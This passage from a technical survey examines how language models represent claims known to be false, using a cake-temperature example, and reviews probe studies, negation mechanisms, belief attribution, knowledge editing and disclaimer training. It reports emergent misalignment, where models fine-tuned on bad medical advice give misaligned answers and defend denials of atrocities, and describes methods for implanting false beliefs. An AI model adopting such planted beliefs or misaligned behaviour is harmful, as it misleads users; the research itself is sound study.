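The test also needs an independent standard for what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a "default belief", the position that the ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. It samples five answers to each question and discards questions that the assistant gets wrong. Discarding them makes sense for studying lies, but here it would exclude exactly the models that had come to believe the 450°F claim.

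The position of the frame matters too, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Cakes normally bake at 450°F, according to Maria", the activations at "450°F" are the same as in a plain assertion. The probe therefore has to be applied at the end of the sentence unless the frame comes first.

### How earlier text moves a probe

Each of the following studies covers only some of these frames. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a probe's score for one sentence depends on the sentences before it. Some examples were school science questions, in which a statement marked as correct, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", came before an answer about which month has the shortest days there. Others described a picture the model could not see, with "Four children are playing in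 some water" coming before "The children are wet."

They then marked the earlier statement as incorrect, or removed it. For Llama 2 7B, a mass-mean probe trained on examples with the earlier statements present gave these average probabilities to conclusions that follow from them:

| Earlier statement | Science questions | Picture descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Marked incorrect | 0.52 | 0.77 |
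| Absent | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Marking a statement as incorrect cancelled nearly all of its effect on the science questions, but made almost no difference on the pictures. The picture result is partly reasonable, because a description can be wrong in one detail, such as the number of children, and still make it likely that somebody is wet. But it also calls for caution with the negated frame, since a claim can still influence a probe after it has been rejected in the text.

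Irrelevant text also changed the scores. For probes trained without any earlier statements, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often affected the scores about as much as the relevant statement did. Training with the earlier statements present reduced the effect of irrelevant text to roughly 40 to 80% of the relevant statement's effect. A six-frame test therefore needs controls with surrounding text that is equally long but unrelated to cakes.

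Schouten and colleagues also asked whether a model accepts an earlier statement as the text presents it or relies on its own estimate of whether the statement is true. In OLMo 7B, instruction tuning pushed the later layers towards accepting the statement as presented. The position of one sentence along a truth direction also partly determines the position of the next. When the researchers shifted the activations of earlier statements towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, the probabilities of conclusions that followed from those statements fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probabilities of conclusions that conflicted with them rose.

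*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes factual correctness from faithfulness to a context. An answer that repeats a false passage can be faithful but wrong. A probe that tracks faithfulness would score the 450°F claim as true after a passage that asserts it, regardless of what the model believes by default.

Whole conversations can have a stronger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no science questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, false answers scored higher than true ones. They suspected that the direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true one, an ambiguity also present in Jayabahu's game. So they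 fitted a new direction on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions.

The new direction still flipped in longer conversations. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness, and in another it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. This happened even though other models or people had written the conversations and Gemma was only reading them back as its own. A science fiction story in the prompt had a much weaker effect. A probe evidently becomes robust to the kinds of disagreement in its training data, but not necessarily to other kinds.

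Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change because the conversation gives the model a role to play. That leaves open whether the model's own beliefs change or the probe is tracking the character's beliefs. The same ambiguity arises in ordinary question answering. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and then froze it. The paper reports that after the user spoke again, the probe's output followed whichever answer the model kept.

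### Fictional and invented statements

A probe need not misclassify fiction if the model represents it as something separate. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", with the statements about invented things from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's study. Dies and colleagues trained a probe on each of 16 models to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled either the invented or the fictional statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many classifications changed.

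| Topic | Invented statements relabelled | Fictional statements relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Medical uses | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% |

The models never changed, so these figures describe how their activations are arranged, not how readily they revise a belief. Fictional statements were far from the factual ones. For cities, their average distance from the true statements was 2.28, compared with 0.40 for false statements and 0.58 for invented ones. A probe can therefore add the fictional cluster to the "true" side with little other change. The invented statements lie close to the boundary, so relabelling them rotates it.

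Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, because Bikini Bottom appears many times in stories the models were trained on. But the name alone also identifies a claim as fictional. The claim that cakes bake at 450°F contains no such clue, so a model would have to connect it to the earlier words "in the novel" to treat it as fiction. The fictional frame tests this directly, because it words the claim the same way as the plain assertion.

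### What role-play changes

In role-play, the model asserts the claim itself, but in someone else's voice. Sturgeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a historical character changes its answers far more than its probe scores. Their design also helps to separate truth from endorsement. For each of 15 personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist, they wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have accepted ("era-believed") and 120 false statements on matching topics that the persona would have rejected ("era-false"). Because both sets are false, a probe that tracks only truth should treat them alike.

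They induced the personas in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and knowledge.
- Up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the character's voice, placed in the prompt, hinted at the character without naming them.
- Fine-tuning used in-character questions and answers.
- Open Character Training, a heavier method, trained the model towards a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then on self-descriptions in character.

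Llama 3.3 70B took on the character's identity in 100% of answers with the system prompt, 98% after fine-tuning and 50% with 32 biographical facts.

Sturgeon and colleagues then measured how much each method changed the probe's scores, and subtracted the change for era-false statements from the change for era-believed ones:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{era-believed}} - \Delta_{\text{era-false}}.$$

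At layer 56 the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for the biographical facts, 0.93 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for Open Character Training. These gaps are in raw probe units, so they can't be compared directly with the shift of only 5% towards "true" after fine-tuning. A positive gap also doesn't require any movement towards "true". At layer 30, for example, the system prompt lowered the scores of era-believed statements, which are the character's own errors, by 0.91, while era-false statements fell by 1.88 and neutral true statements by 2.38. After fine-tuning, era-believed statements scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, while statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

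The controls weaken the case that this effect depends on the particular character. In Llama at layer 30, a persona's own biographical facts produced a gap of 0.88, but facts from other personas' lives produced 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts produced about 0.35. Much of the effect in Llama may come from historical or biographical material in general. In Qwen3 8B, however, only the persona's own facts produced a positive gap on average.

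The models' behaviour was more selective. When challenged, the fine-tuned Llama models stood by era-false statements 0.5% of the time, compared with 14% for era-believed statements and 65% for true statements that the persona would have accepted. They often withdrew an era-believed claim while staying in character. For example, they could keep speaking as Darwin after giving up belief in the luminiferous aether.

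#### Endorsement and truth

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate era-believed statements from era-false ones. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. The truth probe gave both groups low scores, −1.10 for era-believed and −0.97 for era-false, compared with +0.41 for the true statements. So the model appears to represent whether Darwin would have accepted a statement separately from whether the statement is true.

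This result is also inconclusive evidence that models have a known-false state. Era-believed statements are errors that people made, while many era-false statements are errors that nobody made. A model that only inferred that both were false would have no obvious reason to separate them. The activations apparently contain information about who would believe a claim as well as whether it is true, which is part of what a known-false state requires. But different prompts generated the two sets of statements, so wording alone might distinguish them. A classifier that sees only the text could check this.

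#### Models trained on harmful advice

Sturgeon and colleagues contrast role-play with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They trained models on bad medical advice, after which Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from zero. Its probe scores for false statements about historical evil moved 28% of the way towards "true", compared with 5% after character fine-tuning and 12% after Open Character Training. The difference persisted when the character models had the same amount of training. The medical-advice model stood by false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time.

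Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. The probe evidence gives this some support, but the 28% figure covers only the two categories whose scores moved most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Scores for neutral falsehoods hardly moved, yet the misaligned models also defended those at high rates. Across the 13 categories, how far the probe scores moved was not significantly related to how often the models defended the claims. Some of what looks like deeper belief may just be a general tendency not to back down.

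Open Character Training is harder to classify. Llama models trained this way denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and a probe retrained on each model gave lower scores to truths that the character's era rejected. The original probe did not confirm that drop. If training a model to pretend can have this effect, researchers cannot assume that it leaves the model's default beliefs intact.

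### How a model processes "not"

The negated frame works only if a model can combine "not" with a claim. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a good answer to the second. But when models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated version in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52%. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

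To find out how models handle negation when they get it right, Yoon and colleagues swapped parts of the attention output between the two versions of a question. In layers 8 to 11 of Gemma 3 12B, "not" changes the activations at the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, the effect passes from these and other words in the question to the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Very little of the effect passes directly from "not" to that token.

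Adding "not" changes the activations at the last token in a similar way for every question, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean change. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted the mean change from these activations, the model went back to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. So "not" seems to add a general signal to negate, and later layers have to find another answer.

In those layers, some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention mechanism, give less weight to the word that identifies the original answer ("Spain"), which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads give more weight to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons then promote particular cities, such as "Paris". Yoon and colleagues confirmed that these components matter by restoring their values from the question without "not". This changed the model's preference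 between the two answers more than restoring randomly chosen components did.

The neurons tend to promote the same answers whatever the original answer was. If they promote "Paris", that helps the model name a city that is not the capital of Spain, but leads it towards the wrong answer when the country is France. Psychology experiments suggest that people instead retrieve the original answer first and use it to work out what to exclude.

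When the model fails, the same components are active but change less. One important head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the suppression is too weak, but their interventions suggest that this is only part of the problem. Removing what the selected heads retrieved from those words fixed only 5% of failures, whereas doubling the change in the selected neurons fixed 41%. The original answer must have other support, and promoting an alternative seems to matter more than suppressing the original.

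Yoon and colleagues reduced these failures with a training method that exaggerates the model's own response to "not". A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The method sets the target scores to

$$\ell(x) + \beta\,[\ell(x^{\text{neg}}) - \ell(x)],$$

where $\ell(x)$ and $\ell(x^{\text{neg}})$ are the scores for the original and negated questions. It chooses the smallest $\beta \geq 1$ that puts another token far enough ahead of the original answer, and requires a bigger lead when the model was more confident. After training on one set of factual questions, Gemma changed its answer in 97% of negated questions of that kind, up from 58%, and in 85% of other kinds, up from 47%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rates about as much, but mostly by teaching the model a few stock answers.

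Because of this mechanism, a model could name a false figure without having stored anything about the false claim. When asked "What is *not* the normal temperature for baking a cake?", it could suppress 350°F and produce 450°F because that is a familiar oven temperature. Reading a complete statement is a different task because the model doesn't need to find a replacement.

### Whether models separate "I believe it" from "it is true"

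Behavioural tests have used the attributed frame for longer. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models of the time on 13,000 questions built from 1,000 true and false sentences. One type of question was "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", to which the correct answer is always yes. The models were right 92% of the time when p was true, but only 54% when it was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98% to 64%, and GPT-4's from 93% to 22%.

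The models checked the claim instead of answering the question about the speaker's belief. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, rejected a user's stated belief that the Chinese government lends dragons to zoos because dragons are mythical. The models did better when the believer was someone else. Accuracy on false claims was about 81% with "James believes that p" and about 92% when another sentence added that Mary did not believe it. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that training for factual accuracy may have made the models reluctant to attribute false beliefs to the user.

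The confusion mostly ran in one direction, since the user's belief did not make models more likely to accept a false claim. When the question was whether p was true, they handled false claims correctly 74.5% of the time without any introduction and 77.4% of the time after "I believe that p". A model with this problem might know that 450°F is wrong and still fail to report that the user believes it, so it would pass the denial check and fail the check on who asserts the claim. These models are old, however, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

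Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used a subtler test on 12 newer models, based on an observation by the philosopher G. E. Moore. He pointed out that saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd, although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. If so, the absurdity should disappear when someone is only reading the words aloud.

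Like people, the models largely judged Moore's sentences more sensible than outright contradictions and less sensible than ordinary statements. Zheng and colleagues then described a pupil, Robin, who reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. Acceptance was higher than for a sincere assertion, by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 points when they did not. For an ordinary sentence in the same setting, the increases were 6 and 15 points. When Robin's remark was not on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that"), acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. This is good behavioural evidence that models distinguish asserting a sentence from repeating it, a distinction the quoted frame depends on.

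Zheng and colleagues also asked whether the models reach these judgments by thinking about what a speaker believes. They used a standard theory in which a listener works backwards from what a speaker would say:

$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s).$$

Here $S(u \mid s)$ is the probability that a speaker in state $s$ says $u$, $P(s)$ is the prior probability of that state, and $L(s \mid u)$ is the probability the listener assigns to it after hearing $u$. If nobody in a given state would say $u$, a listener who hears $u$ should rule that state out.

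Each model rated what a speaker named Robin would say in 12 different states and, separately, which states she might be in after saying each sentence. When predicting what she would say, most models followed the rule "assert only what you believe". If Robin has seen evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't, they expected her to say that it is not safe, and most ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that." But when given that sentence and asked which states she might be in, many of the same models accepted this state. Across the four model families, models accepted between 2 and 34% of the states that their own predictions of what Robin would say had ruled out. With reasoning switched on, this rose to between 27 and 58%.

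The models' written reasoning suggests why. Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, and models often applied a rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin believed. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the mismatch in the ratings supports the same explanation. A test with less famous sentences, such as one in which Robin reads out a recipe for cakes at 450°F and then sets her own oven, would give models less to recall.

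## Using knowledge editing to mark a claim as false

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to alter one fact, usually written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (cake, normal baking temperature, 350°F). The most studied methods, called locate-and-edit, find where the model recalls the fact and change the weights there. That makes editing an obvious candidate for teaching a model that a claim is false.

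### How a rank-one edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To locate facts, they gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring the one at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, mostly through the small neural networks in the middle layers. They hypothesise that these networks take in a representation of the subject and output stored information about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

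ROME edits the second weight matrix, $W$, of one such network. It treats $W$ as a lookup table in which a key $k$ goes in and a value $Wk$ comes out. The key $k_*$ stands for the subject: it is the input to $W$ at the last token of "cake", averaged over 50 short random openings. The value stands for what the model recalls about cakes. To replace it with a new value $v_*$, ROME sets

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

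Here $\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix, and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the value we want and the current one. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common, and its inverse limits changes to other stored facts. The added term is "rank-one", meaning that it is a column vector times a row vector. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

Suppose the key for "cake" is (1, 1), and the two numbers in a value say how strongly it promotes "350" and "450". The network currently returns (5, 1) and we want (1, 5). If $C$ is the identity matrix, then $\Lambda$ = (−4, 4)/2 = (−2, 2), and the edit adds

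$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & -2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

to $W$. For "cake" this adds (−4, 4) to the output, giving (1, 5). For a subject with the key (1, −1) it adds nothing.

Real values don't have a number labelled "450", so ROME has to search for one that works. It looks for the vector $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(\text{450} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big),$$

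where $P_z$ is the model's prediction when the network returns $z$ at "cake", $p$ is "The normal temperature for baking a cake is", and the $x_j$ are the random openings. The second term penalises changes in how the model completes $p'$, "Cake is a", so that it still knows what a cake is. (The cake example is only an illustration, because Meng and colleagues did not study numerical knowledge.)

The first term rewards the model for producing "450" after the prompt, and no term represents whether the claim is true or who makes it. A successful edit changes the model's answer from 350°F to 450°F. The reverse edit, applied to a model that believes 450°F, would restore the right answer but store nothing about 450°F being a mistake, so the model would deny 450°F only by inference. Hase and colleagues make a related complaint about edit requests in general. A request such as "The Space Needle is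 in" → "London" comes without the source, evidence or conversation that a person would use to decide whether to believe the claim or just remember that somebody said it.

### Editing in a negation

An editor could instead try to write the sentence "Cakes do not normally bake at 450°F" into the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of edit in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* One of their examples is the actress Danielle Darrieux, whose mother tongue was French. They edited models with either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". They then had the models complete either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" or "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and counted how often the answer was "English". That answer fits the edit if the edit and the query are both affirmative or both negated,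 and contradicts it otherwise.

They tried nine locate-and-edit methods on four datasets, with 2,000 edits per dataset. The methods included MEMIT, an extension of ROME that makes many edits at once, and AlphaEdit, which restricts the change to directions that should not affect other stored facts. For Llama 3 8B, the table gives the lowest and highest percentages of exact matches with the edited answer across the nine methods.

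| Dataset | Affirmative edit and query | Affirmative edit, negated query | Negated edit and query | Negated edit, affirmative query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 96–98 | 76–86 |
| ZsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 94–96 | 82–92 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 59–74 | 34–56 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 77–96 | 67–82 |

The last column shows how often a model gave the denied answer after a negated edit, and its results are the most discouraging for marking claims as false. An example would be editing in "Cakes do not bake at 450°F", asking what temperature cakes bake at, and getting "450°F". The edited answers in Multi-CounterFact are falsehoods chosen because models assign them a lower probability than the truth, so an edit meant to deny a claim usually made the model assert it. After editing with AdaEdit, Qwen2.5 7B gave the edited answer to affirmative ZsRE queries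 slightly more often when the edit was negated (89.7%) than when it was affirmative (87.5%).

The results for negated queries are harder to interpret because unedited models also have trouble with "not", as Yoon and colleagues found. Some of the failures in the second column may therefore have nothing to do with editing, and the scores don't correct for this. On Wiki-CounterFact, the models rarely gave the edited answer to a negated query, so Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they say that every method collapsed on every dataset. But even there, the edited answer remained more probable than the original one in 76 to 81% of cases.

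A second test asked the edited models to judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" as true or false. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B gave the edited answer 93% of the time but called the matching statement true only 37% of the time. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 98% and 65%. Like the gravity model that Slocum and colleagues trained, the edited models often used a claim in an answer but rejected it when asked whether it was true.

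In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tried to make models better at spotting false or unsupported statements that contain "not" by editing in negated facts. Writing 1,000 of these facts into Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit slightly improved its judgments of negated text but worsened its judgments of affirmative text on one dataset. They left out ROME and MEMIT because both did much more damage to affirmative knowledge.

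### Why "not" might make so little difference

In "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the "not" comes after "Darrieux" and can't affect earlier activations. The key at "Darrieux", and the value the edited network returns for it, are therefore the same with or without "not". Any difference has to come from later tokens and layers.

The new value may promote "English" too strongly for the later processing of "not" to overcome, but this is an inference. Liu and colleagues similarly propose that editing ties the subject directly to the answer and mostly bypasses the words between them, though their experiments measure outputs and don't establish the mechanism. The same reasoning would explain the negated edits, because the search only has to find a value that makes "English" likely after "is not", and one that makes it likely after almost anything would work.

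One way to test this would be to put the negation first, as in "It is not the case that the mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", which could change the key. However, ROME averages its key over random openings so that the edit works regardless of the earlier text, and this might also make the edit insensitive to an early "not".

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found related evidence in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* Models edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". They compared the gradients for facts and their negations, meaning the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each answer more likely. The gradients were very similar, so a change that strengthens one answer will tend to strengthen the other. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the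 problem is not just due to where ROME reads its key.

### Effects on connected facts

If Lionel Messi changes teams, he may also change leagues and countries. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects and built RippleEdits, a benchmark for them, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They counted only successful edits, and only questions about facts the model knew beforehand, so a failure meant the model had not connected the new fact with its other knowledge.

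The editing methods averaged 38 to 66% accuracy across models and datasets. They were good at applying an edit when the subject was called by another name, but in GPT-2 XL, ROME got only about 38% of questions right when the model had to combine the edited fact with a second one. Edits to well-known subjects were especially unreliable. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, so edits about a subject as familiar as cake may also work poorly.

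Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the model unedited and beginning the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. On LLaMA 7B, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points. This suggests that the models could work out many of the fact's consequences when it was in the prompt. But the prompt asks the model to pretend, so its answers are not evidence of belief.

Newer methods do much better, although they don't use rank-one editing. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on two-step questions and how often a model stated the edited fact and then contradicted it. For example, an edited model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then correct itself to Paris.

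| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: two-step accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: self-contradiction | Qwen2.5 7B: two-step accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B: self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10.3% | 24.2% | 31.3% | 29.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0% | 29.4% | 31.3% | 30.8% |
| CaKE | 69.3% | 14.3% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| CODE | 67.0% | 6.5% | 75.3% | 5.8% |
| CODE, extra examples | 79.3% | 3.2% | 77.3% | 2.2% |

CaKE trains on additional multi-step examples, so the last row is its fairest comparison. CODE, the method Li and colleagues propose, begins with a story that explains the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to dismantle the Eiffel Tower and move it to Rome. The original model answers questions with this story in its prompt, and a copy learns from the best answers. The copy then writes its own answers without seeing the story, and is trained to bring its predictions at each token closer to those of the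 model that can see it. When the same procedure was run without a story, Qwen contradicted itself 54.4% of the time.

Li and colleagues argue that overwriting isolated facts inherently produces contradictions. Their main evidence is that when they made an unedited Qwen model begin its answer with a false fact, the rest of the answer contradicted it 95.6% of the time, or 6.6% when the prompt included an explanatory story. This is weak evidence about editing, because the unedited model still has the original fact and should correct the false one. The result is more interesting as an example of how a model rejects a claim. A model that outputs "450°F" and then explains that this is wrong has both stated and denied the claim, which is much of what representing it as known to be false requires. But editing produces this behavior unintentionally and only some of the time.

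### Belief revision as a standard

It is not always clear what a correct edit should change. Hase and colleagues point out that editing is a form of belief revision, and that philosophers have not settled how a rational agent should revise its beliefs when it gets new information. According to one standard theory, the agent should give up the beliefs that explain and inform least, but there is no agreed way to identify them.

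Marking a claim as false is difficult because it often leaves many possibilities open. Learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, for example, doesn't tell you where they live now. A model that believed cakes should be baked at 450°F and learned only that this was wrong would have to spread its confidence over 325°F, 350°F, 375°F and so on, in proportions that depend on its other beliefs. ROME can't be used to specify that change because it requires a specific new answer as its target.

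Even an affirmative edit does not specify which other beliefs should stay fixed. *EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a statement that two cities in different countries are near each other. Either city could have moved, and models became less certain which country a city was in after reading such a statement. Describing an event that caused the change generally made their answers more certain. For cakes, the description might say either that recipes had changed or that thermometers had been misread, and these would affect a bakery's equipment budget differently.

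To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate what a rational agent should believe. In this world, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. If $u$ ranges over places of education, the probability of occupation $o$ for person $s$ is

$$p(o \mid s) = \sum_u p(o \mid u)\, p(u \mid s).$$

If an edit raises the probability that someone attended a particular university to 0.95, and 60% of its graduates are politicians, the probability that this person is a politician should be at least 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Hase and colleagues trained a small model on text about the world, then edited the model by rank-one fine-tuning. It learned the edited fact perfectly, but when the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a connected question, it gave the new answer 1% of the time. In one example, it also failed to accept the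 edited sentence when "is true" followed it.

The model had only 83 million parameters and did not seem to understand "not" or "is true" before the edit either, so the result is weak evidence about what larger models could do. The standard is also more demanding than some uses of editing require. If a model already believes the baking temperature is 350°F, marking 450°F as a known falsehood should not change any of its beliefs about baking. The edit only has to add the belief that some people or documents claim 450°F and are wrong.

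### What an edit would have to do

Knowledge editing works best when the goal is only to replace an answer. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the correct answer 79% of the time, compared with 83% before the edit. Each edit needs one example and a small change to one matrix. Slocum and colleagues found that training on synthetic documents implants a claim more deeply, but someone who only wants a model to stop answering "450°F" may not need that depth.

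The rank-one formula would also allow a more ambitious edit, because $v_*$ can be any vector. An editor could look for a value that gives the right answers to several questions at once, by minimising

$$-\log P_z(\text{350} \mid q_1) - \log P_z(\text{450} \mid q_2) - \log P_z(\text{false} \mid q_3).$$

Here $q_1$ asks for the normal baking temperature of a cake, $q_2$ asks what wrong temperature a certain leaflet gives for a cake, and $q_3$ asks whether it is true that a cake normally bakes at 450°F. Success on new wordings of all three would cover the first three of the five checks, which are stating the claim, saying who asserts it, and denying it. But the model retrieves much the same value at "cake" in all three questions, so the rest of the question has to determine how the model uses that value. The negation tests suggest that current edits are bad at this.

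A more modest option is to make the leaflet the subject of the edit and store the fact that the leaflet gives 450°F for cakes. This adds an attribution without changing what is stored under the key for "cake", but the model would still need to connect the attribution with what it knows about baking to recognise that the figure is wrong. The wordings should also include reversed ones, such as "The leaflet that gives 450°F for cakes is", because ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

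To pass the fourth check, the edited model should still write 350 into the smart oven's code as reliably as before. An edit that makes the model more likely to produce "450" whenever cakes come up could easily fail this check.

The fifth check needs a probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences, applied before and after the edit. It also needs a control, because the edit directly changes the activations at "cake" and could shift the probe's score without changing how the model represents the claim's truth. A second copy of the model, edited to store the leaflet's 450°F as a correct figure, could serve as the control. If the claim gets the same probe score in both copies, the edit has stored the number but not the fact that it is false.

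## Training on claims marked as false

A knowledge edit targets a single answer, but a training document can contain a claim, its source and a warning that the claim is wrong. An obvious way to teach a model that the 450°F claim is false is therefore to train it on documents that state the claim under a disclaimer. Ideally, the model would learn both what the documents claim and that it is false.

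### What the loss rewards

Suppose a training document opens with a disclaimer $d$ ("The following article is false") and later reads "The normal temperature for baking a cake is 450°F." If $c$ is the text between the disclaimer and the number, the loss on the number is

$$-\log p(450 \mid d, c).$$

Training lowers this loss by making "450" more probable after the disclaimer. That prediction is correct, since the article gives 450°F. But a user who later asks about cakes won't include a disclaimer in the prompt, and the loss has no term for what the model should predict without one.

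When the disclaimer is moved to the end, it can no longer affect the prediction of "450", because a model predicts each token only from earlier ones. But training now rewards the model for predicting "false" after reading the claim, which is closer to the denial we want.

Whether a model has any reason to pay attention to a disclaimer at the top depends on what else is in the training data. As an illustration, imagine 100 documents about cakes. Ninety carry a marker and give 450°F, and ten have no marker and give 350°F. A model that ignores the marker has to make the same prediction in both cases. The best it can do is to give "450" a probability of 0.9 and "350" a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of

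$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.325$$

nats per prediction (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that uses the marker can bring its loss close to zero, so training favours using it, and that model answers "350" when there is no marker. Even one unmarked document in a hundred would leave 0.056 nats to gain.

If the ten unmarked documents are removed, a model that always answers "450" and a model that answers "450" only after the marker fit the remaining 90 equally well. Which of the two training produces then depends on the model's starting weights and how training changes them.

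A toy model gives some idea of what to expect. Let the log-odds of "450" over "350" be $a$ without the marker and $a + b$ with it. Suppose that before training $a = -4$ and $b = 0$, so the probability of "450" is about 2% either way. Training on marked documents raises $a$ and $b$ equally, because the gradient is the same for both. When $a + b$ reaches 4, $a$ has risen to 0 and $b$ to 4, so the probability of "450" is 98% with the marker and 50% without it.

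How much the unmarked answer changes depends on how implausible the claim was to begin with:

| Starting value of $a$ | P(450) without marker, before training | P(450) without marker, after training |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 12% |
| −4 | 2% | 50% |
| −2 | 12% | 73% |

If the documents had no marker, the last column would be 98% in every row. Real models have billions of weights, and a disclaimer may have much more or much less influence on the prediction than $b$ does here, so the exact figures mean little. But the toy model gives a reason to expect disclaimers to work best for claims to which a model already assigns a very low probability.

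Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a real model on something like the marked and unmarked documents. They wanted the model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt, and to believe it only when it was there. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on generated documents about 1,025 facts, putting a tag containing the relevant fact before each document. About 6% of the training examples were ordinary conversations, many with an empty tag or none, which trained the model to answer as it had before.

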